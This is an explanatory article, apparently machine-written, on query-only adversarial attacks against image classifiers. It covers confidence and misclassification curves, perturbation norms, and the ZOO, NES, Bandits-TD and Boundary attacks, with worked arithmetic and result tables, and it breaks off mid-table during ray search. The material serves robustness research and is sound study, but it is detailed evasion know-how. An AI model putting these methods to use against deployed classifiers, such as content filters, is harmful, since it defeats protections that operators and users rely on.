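# Query-only attacks on image classifiers: how confidence and misclassification change with perturbation size

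## What the attacker sees and what the two curves measure

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture altered, often very slightly, so that the classifier picks a wrong label while a person still sees what was there before. The problem is older than modern image recognition. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists work on spam filters from 2004 among the early cases. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to make adversarial examples by following the gradient, the list of numbers that gives how fast the classifier's output changes as each element of the picture changes. They needed the model itself to compute the gradient.

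Query-only attacks work without access to the model's internals. The attacker sends an altered picture, reads the answer, and alters the picture again until the label changes or the query limit is reached. Each picture sent and the answer returned count as one query.

Researchers use two curves to show how much alteration it takes to fool a classifier. A confidence curve shows the classifier's confidence in the correct label as the alteration grows. A misclassification curve shows the share of images in a collection that the classifier gets wrong at each size of alteration. The two curves carry different information and can diverge widely.

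### From picture to label

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers. An ordinary image file stores each of them as a whole brightness level from 0 to 255, and attack papers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1. The classifier turns these numbers into one raw score per class, the logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities: with K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, class k gets

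p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1, and the label is the class with the largest probability. Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe the same steps from logits to softmax to label in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Because the exponential function is increasing, the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability. The classifier's confidence in a class is the probability it gives that class. Below, "confidence" alone means confidence in the true class.

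The margin is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class. The classifier is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. The attack in *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) works by reducing this margin, and *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) uses its sign to test whether an attack has worked. An attacker can compute the margin from logits or from probabilities, and the two values differ in size but always have the same sign.

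Confidence is a looser guide to the label than the margin is. When the margin is zero, the true class ties with a rival for first place. The two tied probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so each is at most 1/2. With K classes, each is also at least 1/K, because the largest of K probabilities that add up to 1 is at least their average. The label therefore changes at a confidence between 1/K and 1/2, which is between 0.001 and 0.5 for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Confidence above 1/2 guarantees the right label and confidence below 1/K guarantees a wrong one, but between those values the label depends on how the other classes share the remaining probability. With ten classes and a confidence of 0.30, the classifier is right if the other nine classes share the rest evenly, at about 0.08 each, and wrong if one of them holds 0.40.

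### What comes back from a query

White-box access gives the attacker the whole model. NIST's broad definition includes the training data and the architecture, but the weights matter most for making adversarial examples because the attacker can use them to compute gradients. Few real attackers have this access. According to NIST, the main reason to study it is to test a system against the worst case.

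An attacker without the weights can use only what the classifier returns. In a score-based attack, the attacker gets a logit or a probability for every class and can compute the margin after each query. This shows whether the last change helped, even if the label stayed the same. In a label-only attack, also called decision-based or hard-label, the attacker gets only the name of the top class, so every answer looks the same until the label changes. *GuidedRay* (2026) assumes a label-only attacker with no access to the architecture, parameters, gradients, logits, confidences or training data. It also assumes that the attacker has at least one image that the classifier already assigns to the target class, which is a modest help.

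(There are in-between cases. An attacker may know the architecture without the weights, or may own a surrogate model, a separate classifier that serves to guess how the target will behave.)

Seeing the classifier's scores clearly helps an attacker, but how much depends on the attack and the classifier. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) treats score-based attacks as generally stronger than label-only ones and harder to defend against. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) write that score-based attacks need dozens of queries and label-only attacks need thousands. Dozens is the low end of the range in their own tests on four undefended classifiers, where Square Attack averaged between 74 and 261 queries per successful attack and NES, an older score-based method, averaged between 347 and 1,406.

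An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack requires a particular one, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. A targeted attack can never need a smaller change than an untargeted one, since reaching the chosen wrong class also counts as reaching some wrong class. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient way of trying every target and keeping the closest. How hard a targeted attack looks depends on how the target is chosen, and they report separate results for a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one. Distances for targeted and untargeted attacks are not directly comparable.

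### How big is a perturbation?

The perturbation is the element-by-element difference between the altered picture and the original. There are three common ways to reduce the 150,528 differences to a single number that measures the perturbation's size.

- The L0 norm counts the elements that changed at all, however much they changed.
- The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length: square every difference, add them up, take the square root.
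- The L-infinity norm is the largest single difference. It puts no limit on how many elements change.

The three measures give different sizes when one pixel changes from black to white. L-infinity is 1, the maximum possible. L2 is √3, about 1.7. L0 is 3, because three colour values changed. Papers differ in how they count L0. *Foolbox* (2017), a Python toolbox for testing classifiers, counts colour values, whereas Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so for them the same change has size 1.

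A perturbation budget is the largest perturbation the attacker may use. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and colleagues gave their attack an L-infinity budget of 0.05 or an L2 budget of 5, along with a limit of 10,000 queries per picture. Later work often keeps the L-infinity budget of 0.05, which lets every element change by up to 0.05 × 255 = 12.75 brightness levels, a twentieth of the full range. Much smaller changes have fooled classifiers. With white-box access, Carlini and Wagner got Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, to err by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change of one level.

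An L2 budget of 5 is harder to picture, because its effect depends on how the attacker distributes it. Spread evenly over the 224 by 224 picture, it changes each element by 5/√150,528 ≈ 0.013, or about 3.3 levels. Concentrated in one spot, it can change 25 elements from 0 to 1, which is roughly eight pixels turned from black to white. A perturbation that uses the full 0.05 on every element has an L2 size of about 19, nearly four times the L2 budget. The two budgets therefore permit quite different perturbations, and a success rate under one does not translate into a success rate under the other.

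L2 budgets can't be compared directly across image sizes. On the 32 by 32 images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, an L2 budget of 5 spread evenly would change each element by about 23 levels.

None of these numbers measures what a person would notice. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance metric captures human perception perfectly. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a later guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the norm-bounded attacker a highly limited model of real threats. They still defend using it, because it is precise enough to test claims against and because a classifier that fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

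### The two curves

A confidence curve plots confidence in the true class against perturbation size, either for a single image or averaged over many. It can be measured in two ways, and papers do not always specify which they use. The first fixes a direction, meaning a pattern of changes, and increases its strength. The second takes, at each size, the lowest confidence that any perturbation up to that size would produce. Along a fixed direction, confidence may fall and then rise again. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges this possibility, though the measured curves mostly fell steadily. The lowest reachable confidence can never rise, because a larger size limit still allows every smaller perturbation.

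A misclassification curve is computed over a dataset and shows the share of pictures that the classifier gets wrong after the attack at each perturbation budget. This share equals one minus the robust accuracy. The curve starts above zero because classifiers also make mistakes on unperturbed pictures. An attack's success rate is measured only on pictures that the classifier got right before the attack. If a classifier is right on 80% of clean pictures and an attack succeeds on half of those, the success rate is 50% and the misclassification rate is 20% + 40% = 60%.

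Carlini and colleagues give a formula that covers both curves. For a budget ε, take each picture x with its true label y, find the altered picture x′ within the budget that makes a chosen loss L as large as possible, and average over the dataset:

average over (x, y) of max L(f(x′), y), with x′ no further than ε from x.

If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the result is the height of the misclassification curve at ε. If L is one minus the confidence, the result is one minus the average of the lowest reachable confidences. The second choice loses information about labels. For example, if two pictures have confidences 0.99 and 0.11 and the classifier gets only the second wrong, their average confidence is 0.55 and half of them are misclassified. Two pictures that both have confidence 0.55 give the same average, but the classifier gets both right.

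Another measure of robustness is the minimum distance, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction for a given picture. If pictures that the classifier gets wrong from the start count as distance zero, the misclassification curve at ε is the share of pictures whose minimum distance is at most ε. Score-based attacks usually work at a fixed budget and try to push the picture over the boundary between two labels. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes label-only attacks as starting with a picture that already gets the wrong label and then shrinking the perturbation. Both kinds of attack can miss a smaller perturbation that also changes the prediction, so the size they find is an upper bound on the minimum distance. A measured misclassification curve can therefore be below the true one but never above it.

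### A worked example

In this example, a three-class classifier gives an image logits of 5 for the true class and 2 and 1 for the others. The attacker has found a direction in which each unit of perturbation lowers the true logit by 2, raises the second by 1 and leaves the third unchanged. Real logits change linearly only over short distances, but assuming they always do makes the arithmetic easier. The last column shows the same classifier with all its logits divided by 2.

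| Perturbation size | Logits | Margin | Confidence | Confidence, logits halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 2, 1 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4, 2.5, 1 | 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 3, 3, 1 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 1.5 | 2, 3.5, 1 | −1.5 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

The margin shrinks by 3 per unit of perturbation and reaches zero at size 1, beyond which the classifier gives the wrong label. Halving the logits halves every margin, but the margin still reaches zero at size 1, so the label flips at the same point. Every confidence in the table changes, but an attacker who reads only labels could not tell the two classifiers apart.

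Scaling the logits also changes the shape of the curve. With the original logits, confidence drops by 0.15 over the first half unit and by 0.32 over the next, so the classifier looks robust to small perturbations and less so to larger ones. With halved logits, the drops are 0.15 and 0.17, and the curve is nearly straight. With doubled logits, confidence goes from almost 1.00 to 0.95 and then to 0.50, so the curve is nearly flat at first and then falls steeply. The logits change at a constant rate in all three versions, so the bend comes entirely from softmax and the scale of its inputs.

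In practice, people rescale logits to calibrate classifiers. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it correctly labels about 80% of the pictures it labels with confidence 0.8. Modern networks are often overconfident, as *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) notes. Temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) analyses, corrects this by dividing all logits by one positive number T. Halving the logits is temperature scaling with T = 2. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) shows in an appendix that the predicted class does not depend on T, so the label stays the same even if T differs from picture to picture.

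Dashtbani and colleagues used this as a defence. They multiply the logits by a fresh random factor at every query, in one version between 0.5 (the halving above) and 10. On CIFAR-10 their classifier's accuracy did not change, while its average calibration error rose from about 0.027 to 0.040. The noise hinders attacks that read scores, but it leaves the boundary between labels in place and, as they concede, does little against attacks that read only labels.

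This holds when every class's logit is multiplied by the same factor. If only the second class's logit in the example is multiplied by 1.5, the tie comes at size 0.57 instead of 1. A correction that treats classes differently can therefore change the minimum distance, but ordinary temperature scaling cannot. If one classifier has confidence 0.79 at some perturbation size and another has 0.59, that difference alone is no reason to think the first is harder to fool. Both values could come from the table, where the prediction flips at the same perturbation size in both columns.

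## 2016 to 2018: estimating the gradient from returned scores

In early 2016, attackers without access to a model's gradient usually trained a copy of the model and attacked the copy. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Nicolas Papernot and colleagues sent inputs to the target, collected the labels and trained a surrogate model on them. An attacker can compute gradients on the surrogate and use them to make adversarial examples, many of which the target also misclassifies. The group used 2,000 label queries to train surrogates with more than 100,000 parameters. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), a follow-up from the same group, used only 800 queries to make commercial classification systems from Amazon and Google mislabel 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered inputs, respectively.

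Adversarial images made on a surrogate model can often fail against the target, though. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) measured this on CIFAR-10 using a surrogate with the same architecture as the target, an advantage most attackers wouldn't have. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, run on the surrogate, changed the target's label for 25.3% of pictures and produced a chosen label in only 5.3% of attempts. The same attack succeeded every time when it used the target's own gradients. Chen and colleagues thought it impractical to train a good enough surrogate for ImageNet.

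Several groups therefore stopped using a copy of the target and worked directly from the scores the target returned. Between August 2017 and July 2018, the number of queries needed for an untargeted attack on an ImageNet picture fell from hundreds of thousands to one or two thousand.

### Changing a few pixels

The earliest of these attacks did not estimate a gradient. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (December 2016), Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan started by picking a pixel at random, giving it an extreme value and checking whether the label changed. On CIFAR-10, at their strongest setting, which allowed values outside the range of a valid picture, almost 80% of the pixels they tried changed the label on their own. On ImageNet they had to change 50 random pixels together, and allowed up to 5,000 tries per picture.

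Their second attack, a greedy local search, keeps every pixel value valid and uses the returned confidence. It begins with a random tenth of the pixels. For each one, it makes a strong trial change, sends the picture to the classifier and records the confidence in the true class. It then permanently changes the five pixels whose trials lowered the confidence most, multiplying their values by 1.5 and wrapping round any value that leaves the valid range. The next round tries only pixels inside squares about ten pixels wide around those five. The search stops when the label changes or after 150 rounds, so it can alter at most 750 pixels.

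Each trial uses one query. Five squares of 100 pixels take up to 500 queries a round, so a full run could take about 75,000. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan reported running times but not query counts. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) later gave an average of 17,000 queries for a success rate of 70% on CIFAR-10. The published local search result closest to that rate is an error rate of 70.23%, from a test in which the search had to push the true class out of the top three. The search succeeded far more often when it only had to change the label, but the number of queries this took is uncertain.

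The attack was effective on small pictures. On CIFAR-10, it raised the misclassification rate of Network in Network, a classifier for small images, from 11.65% to 97.63%. The successful attacks changed 3.75% of the pixels on average, or about 38 of 1,024. On ImageNet, the attack raised the rate for one VGG network from 58.27% to 93.59%, with about 216 of 50,176 pixels changed. For a deeper VGG network with 19 layers, the rate rose from 46.40% to 72.07%. These rates include pictures that the networks misclassified before the attack. If all of those stayed misclassified, the attack succeeded on about 97%, 85% and 48% of the rest, respectively.

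Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan describe their search as an implicit approximation to the gradient. They checked this on ImageNet by computing the real gradient, and found a fairly loose connection. The 10% of pixels with the largest gradients contained more than 23% of the pixels that the search had picked, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, changed only one pixel, kept its colour valid, and searched much harder for it. They used differential evolution, an algorithm that improves a population of candidate solutions by comparing them. Each candidate consists of the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. The search starts with 400 random candidates. In each generation, the algorithm makes a new candidate for every existing one by taking a random candidate and adding half the difference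 between two others. (The paper prints a plus sign where the standard rule has a minus.) The new candidate replaces the existing one if it scores better, for example by giving the target class a higher probability. With 400 new candidates in each of up to 100 generations, a search can take 40,000 queries. Searches averaged between 12,400 and 20,000 queries on three CIFAR-10 networks and 25,600 on AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier.

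The paper has two sets of CIFAR-10 results. On a version of the dataset from the data-competition site Kaggle, in which many pictures are rotated, blurred or noisy, the attack fooled the three networks on 63.5% to 72.9% of pictures. Su and colleagues tried all nine wrong classes for each picture and counted a success if any of them worked, so each success could involve up to nine searches. On the original test pictures, counting only those that the networks had classified correctly, the success rate was between 22.6% and 35.2%. This second set is the better guide to how often changing one pixel fools a network on a clean picture. On ImageNet, the attack worked on 16% of 150 pictures.

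The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) quotes a success rate of 70.97% for the one-pixel attack and an average confidence of 97.47% in the wrong labels. Neither figure is in the current version of the one-pixel attack paper, where the average confidence never exceeds 80%.

The table lists results from both pixel searches. The confidence is the average for the wrong label, over successful attacks only.

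| Pixels changed | Search | Classifier and pictures | Misclassified | Confidence in wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One-pixel | Network in Network, original CIFAR-10 | 35.2% | 0.60 |
| 1 | One-pixel | AllConv, Kaggle CIFAR-10 | 68.7% | 0.79 |
| 3 | One-pixel method | AllConv, Kaggle CIFAR-10 | 86.5% | 0.79 |
| 5 | One-pixel method | AllConv or Network in Network, Kaggle CIFAR-10 | 86.3% | 0.77 |
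| about 38 | Local | Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 97.6% (11.7% before) | 0.47 |
| 1 | One-pixel | AlexNet, ImageNet | 16.0% | 0.23 |
| about 216 | Local | VGG CNN-S, ImageNet | 93.6% (58.3% before) | 0.29 |

Raising the limit from one pixel to three fooled AllConv on many more pictures but didn't change the confidence of the wrong answers. The higher limit can't have caused the slight drop at five pixels, since an attacker allowed five pixels may still change only three. Either the search missed solutions or the five-pixel experiment used a different classifier. According to the paper's text, both experiments used AllConv, but a table caption assigns the five-pixel one to Network in Network.

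Confidences on ImageNet are low partly because the searches are designed to lower the probability of the true class, not to raise that of any particular wrong class. The wrong class that ends up on top may therefore have a probability of only a quarter.

One-pixel attacks also change that pixel a lot. Su and colleagues found that successful attacks moved its colour values by 123 to 158 brightness levels on average, depending on the network. The L-infinity size was therefore at least 0.48 on average, about ten times the common budget of 0.05.

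### ZOO: one slope at a time

ZOO estimates the gradient itself. The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which means optimisation that uses a function's values and not its derivatives. Chen and colleagues took over the objective of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack and rewrote it for an attacker who sees only probabilities. For an untargeted attack, ZOO looks for the picture x that minimises

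‖x − x₀‖² + c · max(log p_true − log p_rival, 0),

where x₀ is the original picture, the first term is the squared L2 size of the perturbation, and p_rival is the highest probability among the wrong classes. The constant c sets how much a wrong label is worth compared with a small change.

The logarithms recover the logits' margin. Softmax gives log p_k = z_k − log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)), and the long term is the same for every class, so it drops out of the difference:

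log p_true − log p_rival = z_true − z_rival.

This helps because probabilities barely change when a classifier is very confident. With two classes, a drop in the margin from 10 to 8 lowers the true class's probability only from 0.99995 to 0.9997, while the difference of the logarithms falls by 2. Once the margin reaches zero, the second term stays at zero and the attack can focus on shrinking the perturbation.

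To find how this objective f changes with element i of the picture, ZOO raises the element slightly, lowers it slightly and compares:

slope_i ≈ [f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i)] / 2h.

Here e_i is a change of 1 in element i alone, and h is 0.0001. The formula is the symmetric difference quotient. Its error shrinks in proportion to h², because the curvature of f affects both values equally and cancels in the subtraction. The error of the one-sided quotient, which compares f(x + h) with f(x), shrinks only in proportion to h. For f(t) = t³ at t = 1, where the true slope is 3, a step of 0.1 gives 3.01 with the symmetric quotient and 3.31 with the one-sided quotient.

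Estimating a full gradient this way takes too many queries. Inception v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour channels, or 268,203 elements, and each element's slope needs two queries, so one gradient needs 536,406. At 20 milliseconds per query, run one after another, that takes about three hours, and a gradient attack may need hundreds of steps. The one-sided formula would reduce the count to 268,204 queries per step, since every slope could share the same f(x), but that is still too many.

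ZOO, the attack by Chen and colleagues, picks 128 elements at random, estimates their slopes with 256 queries, updates those elements immediately and moves on to another batch, so it never computes a full gradient. For large pictures it also searches over fewer elements. It works on a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, and enlarges it by interpolation to 299 by 299. Estimating a slope for every number then takes 6,144 queries. However, enlarged perturbations are smooth, and for some pictures no smooth perturbation works. For hard cases ZOO increases the grid to 64 by 64 and later to 128 by 128, sampling more often from the regions where the perturbation has already grown large.

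On CIFAR-10, untargeted ZOO succeeded on every picture with an average L2 perturbation of 0.200, compared with 0.180 for the white-box attack. On ImageNet, it fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of 150 pictures within 1,500 rounds, or at most 384,000 queries per picture. Its average L2 perturbation was 1.20, compared with 0.37 for the white-box attack, which succeeded on every picture. An evaluator with only ZOO's ImageNet results would have overestimated the perturbation needed by a factor of about three.

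Chen and colleagues also tried a deliberately hard targeted attack. Inception v3 classified a picture of a bagel correctly with 97.0% confidence, and the target was "grand piano", which had a probability of 0.0006%. The gap in logits was ln(97.0/0.0006) ≈ 12. The attack first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. It failed without the step-by-step enlargement of the grid. At the end, "grand piano" had the highest probability, at just over 0.6%, and "bagel" had about 0.6%. An average confidence curve would show this as a drop from 97% to about 0.6%, even though the label had only just changed.

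*AutoZOOM* (2018) also searched a smaller space, but used an autoencoder, a network that learns from unlabelled pictures to compress and rebuild them. The larger saving in queries came from estimating the whole gradient at once instead of one element at a time.

### NES: all elements at once, in random directions

Ilyas and colleagues adapted natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method for optimisation without derivatives. They had described the approach in a preliminary paper, *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (December 2017). For each query, the attack changes every pixel value by a small random amount. It combines the resulting changes in the score to estimate the gradient.

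Let F be the score that the attacker wants to change, g its gradient at the picture x, and u a list of random numbers, one per element, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For a small number σ, two queries give the slope of F in the direction u:

[F(x + σu) − F(x − σu)] / 2σ ≈ g₁u₁ + g₂u₂ + … + g_d u_d.

Now multiply this slope by u. Element i of the result is g_i·u_i² plus a term g_j·u_j·u_i for every other element j. On average u_i² is 1, because the variance is 1, and u_j·u_i is 0, because the numbers are independent. The average of element i is therefore g_i, which is what the attacker wants. With n random directions the estimate is

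ĝ = (1/2nσ) · Σ [F(x + σu_k) − F(x − σu_k)] · u_k.

Querying in pairs greatly reduces the noise in the estimate. Single queries would also give the right average, through F(x + σu)·u/σ, but if F(x) is 0.5 and σ is 0.001, the value that Ilyas and colleagues used, each sample contains the term 500·u. This term is noise hundreds of times larger than a typical slope, and averaging it away would take an enormous number of samples. In a pair, F(x) appears once with each sign and cancels.

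A picture with only two elements is enough to follow the steps. Take x = (0.50, 0.50), let F be the margin, with F(x) = 0.24, and let the true gradient be (4, −2) throughout. The attacker, who doesn't know the gradient, draws two directions:

| Direction u | F(x + σu) | F(x − σu) | Slope | Slope times u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.5) | 0.2438 | 0.2362 | 3.8 | (4.56, 1.90) |
| (−0.3, 1.4) | 0.2360 | 0.2440 | −4.0 | (1.20, −5.60) |
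| Average | | | | (2.88, −1.85) |

The first direction alone gives the second element the wrong sign. The average has the correct sign for both elements, but its first element is well below 4.

For an L-infinity budget, the attack uses only the signs of the estimated gradient. It lowers the first element and raises the second by a fixed step of 0.03, reaching (0.47, 0.53), where the margin is 0.24 − 0.12 − 0.06 = 0.06. Another step with the same signs would reach (0.44, 0.56). If the budget is 0.05, this exceeds it, so the attack projects the picture back onto the budget by limiting each change to 0.05. At the resulting point, (0.45, 0.55), the margin is 0.24 − 0.20 − 0.10 = −0.06, and the label is wrong. The two gradient estimates take eight queries.

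With two elements, ZOO's method would also have taken eight queries, and its slopes would have been exact. Random directions save queries only when there are far more elements than the attacker can test. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 sampled points per step against Inception v3, where a full set of slopes takes 536,406 queries. They gave each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures a random target class and an L-infinity budget of 0.05, and reached the target for 99.2% of them. The median number of queries was 11,550, or 231 steps of 50. They estimated that their method needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient estimates, but they did not compare it directly with ZOO, which measures perturbations in L2.

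An estimate from 50 points is very rough. Twenty-five random directions in a space of 268,203 dimensions capture on average 25/268,203 of the gradient's squared length. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is then only about 0.01, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. A single step is therefore nearly perpendicular to the true gradient, but over many steps the independent errors largely cancel while the small correct part adds up.

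An attack can succeed with an inaccurate gradient. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) took the signs of the true gradient for 1,000 ImageNet images, kept a random 20% of the signs and replaced the rest with random ones. About 60% of the signs were then correct, because half of the random ones matched by chance. After one step of 0.05 along these signs, more than 60% of the images were misclassified.

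Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) is closely related to NES. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) used it to produce adversarial examples without gradients. Its random directions contain only +1 and −1. In the example above, the slopes along (1, 1) and (1, −1) are 2 and 6. Multiplying each direction by its slope gives (2, 2) and (6, −6), whose average is exactly the gradient, (4, −2). This exact match is lucky, and two directions can produce it only in two dimensions. The paper also tested NES and ZOO, and described the choice between such methods as relatively unimportant because any attack gives a valid lower bound on how often a classifier can fail.

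### Bandits-TD: keeping what earlier queries revealed

*Prior Convictions* proves that NES is close to the best possible estimator when the attacker has few queries and no prior knowledge of the gradient. The NES estimate nearly agrees with that of least squares, a classical method that is optimal under those conditions. Any large improvement therefore had to come from prior knowledge, and Ilyas and colleagues found two regularities to use.

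The gradient changes little from one step of an NES attack to the next. The true gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. NES discards its estimate after each step, although that estimate would have been a good starting point for the next one.

Neighbouring pixels also have similar gradients, just as they tend to have similar colours, so averaging the gradient over square tiles leaves it pointing in roughly the same direction. An attacker can therefore estimate one value per tile for each colour channel. Tiles of 6 by 6 pixels cut the number of unknowns by a factor of 36. ZOO's small grid had already exploited this similarity, but without measuring how strong it was.

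The resulting attack is Bandits-TD, with T for time and D for data. In a bandit problem, a player chooses an action each round and learns only how well that action did. Here the action is a guess v at the gradient, stored at the coarse resolution of the tiles. In each round the attack draws a random direction u and makes two queries, one with the picture moved slightly along v + δu and one along v − δu, where δ is a small number. It uses the difference between the two scores to decide which way to correct v. In the two-element example, take v = (1, 1) and u = (0, 1). The margin is lower along v + δu because the gradient's second element is −2, so the attack lowers the second element of v. It then moves the picture one step according to v and keeps v for the next round. Each step takes two queries, compared with 50 for NES.

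*Prior Convictions* compared attacks on 10,000 ImageNet images, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The table shows those results alongside the earlier ones, all for Inception v3. The averages include only successful attacks.

| Attack | Goal | Perturbation measure | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | any wrong class | L2, average 1.20 | 88.9% | at most 384,000 |
| NES, original test | random target class | L-infinity, at most 0.05 | 99.2% | median 11,550 |
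| NES, 2018 comparison | any wrong class | L-infinity | 77.8% | average 1,735 |
| Bandits-TD | any wrong class | L-infinity | 95.4% | average 1,117 |
| NES, 2018 comparison | any wrong class | L2 | 65.6% | average 2,938 |
| Bandits-TD | any wrong class | L2 | 84.5% | average 1,858 |

NES looks much weaker in the 2018 comparison than in its original test, even though the 2018 goal was easier. The lower query limit probably accounts for much of this. The original test allowed up to a million queries, and its median of 11,550 queries was already above the 2018 limit. A success rate is therefore a poor measure of how easy a classifier is to fool unless the query limit is given with it.

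The averages also understate the advantage of Bandits-TD, because only its average includes the hard pictures that NES failed on. On the pictures that NES solved, Bandits-TD averaged 703 queries to NES's 1,735 under L-infinity (2.5 times fewer), and 999 to 2,938 under L2 (2.9 times fewer). *Prior Convictions* claims a factor of five for L2 in its text, but its table does not support that. Carrying the guess over from step to step, without the tiles, cut the failure rate under L-infinity from 22.2% to 11.6%, and adding the tiles cut it to 4.6%.

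These methods are now mainly of historical interest as ways to save queries, because random searches that estimate no gradient overtook them from 2019. The first was SimBA, which Guo and colleagues compared with this generation of attacks. Square Attack came next, and it needed about a fifth as many queries as NES in the 2026 tests by Dashtbani and colleagues.

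## From late 2017: attacks that see only the predicted label

ZOO, NES and Bandits-TD all need scores, so an operator can stop them by returning only the name of the top class. Query-only attacks are still possible, because a label shows which side of a boundary a picture is on. If the classifier labels the original picture correctly and gives another picture a different label, the label must change somewhere on the straight line between them. The attacker can find the place by querying the midpoint, then the midpoint of the half that contains the change, and so on. Ten queries narrow the interval by a factor of about a thousand. The attacker then knows the distance from the original to the boundary in that direction, and can look for directions in which it is shorter.

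The 2016 surrogate attack by Papernot's group also used only labels. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (December 2017) noted that it worked on simple datasets such as handwritten digits but had not yet been shown to work on CIFAR or ImageNet. Their Boundary Attack needs no surrogate and works on both.

### The Boundary Attack

The Boundary Attack starts from a picture that the classifier gives a wrong label and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. If any wrong class will do, the starting picture is random noise, and the attacker draws new noise if the classifier gives it the original's label. For a targeted attack, the starting picture can be any picture the classifier assigns to the target class.

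The attack then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random number for each element and scale the whole set to a small fraction δ of the current distance from the original. Add it to the picture and adjust the result so that its distance from the original is unchanged. The picture has now moved sideways, on a sphere around the original.
2. Query the result. If it gets the right label, discard it and draw again.
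3. Otherwise, move it straight towards the original by a small fraction ε of the distance and query again.
4. Keep the new picture if its label is still wrong. If not, return to the picture from before step 1.

With ε at 0.01, a hundred successful rounds shrink the distance to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of what it was.

The attack adjusts both step sizes as it goes. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of those steps should keep the wrong label. When far fewer do, the steps are too long for the boundary to look flat, and the attack reduces their size, δ. When half or more do, it increases δ. It likewise shortens the inward step, ε, if too few inward steps succeed and lengthens it if too many do. Progress gets harder near the end, and the attack has converged when ε has shrunk almost to zero.

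Brendel and colleagues reported the median squared change per element. Converted to L2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the Boundary Attack's median for ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, was about 0.12. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack reached 0.18 and DeepFool, another white-box attack, 0.11. The order was the same on the two other ImageNet classifiers they tested. An attacker who sees only labels can therefore find perturbations about as small as those found with gradients. However, the Boundary Attack used 1.2 million queries per picture on ResNet-50, averaged over 20 pictures, while DeepFool needed 7 predictions and 37 gradients.

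Targeted attacks ended much further from the original image. On VGG-19, the median distance was about 1.22 for a random target class and 0.21 for any wrong class. Carlini and Wagner's attack reached 0.93 for the same targets.

The Boundary Attack also got past defensive distillation, a training method that had seemed to stop gradient attacks. Distillation trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first one, at a high softmax temperature, and then runs it at temperature 1. This multiplies the logits going into softmax, so the probabilities saturate near 0 and 1 and the gradient of the usual training loss almost vanishes. Distillation had cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. But scaling the logits does not hinder an attack that reads only labels. The Boundary Attack's median perturbation was 1.08 times as long on distilled networks as on ordinary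 ones for handwritten digits, and 1.5 times as long for CIFAR-10. Brendel and colleagues describe these sizes as fairly similar, which understates the difference for CIFAR-10, but both increases are far smaller than the results of gradient attacks had suggested.

### Ray search: a distance for every direction

The Boundary Attack learns little from a failed step. A family of attacks that began with OPT, published by Cheng and colleagues in 2018, turned the problem into minimising an ordinary function. For a direction θ from the original picture x, let

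g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 at which x + λ·θ/‖θ‖ gets a wrong label.

If no point along the ray gets a wrong label, g(θ) is infinite. The lowest value of g over all directions is exactly the minimum distance in L2. An attacker who sees only labels can measure g by binary search. Suppose that the label changes at distance 5.3 in some direction, and that the attacker knows only that it is wrong at distance 8:

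| Query | Distance tried | Label | The change lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | right | 4 and 8 |
| 2 | 6 | wrong | 4 and 6 |
| 3 | 5 | right | 5 and 6 |
| 4 | 5.5 | wrong | 5 and 5.5 |
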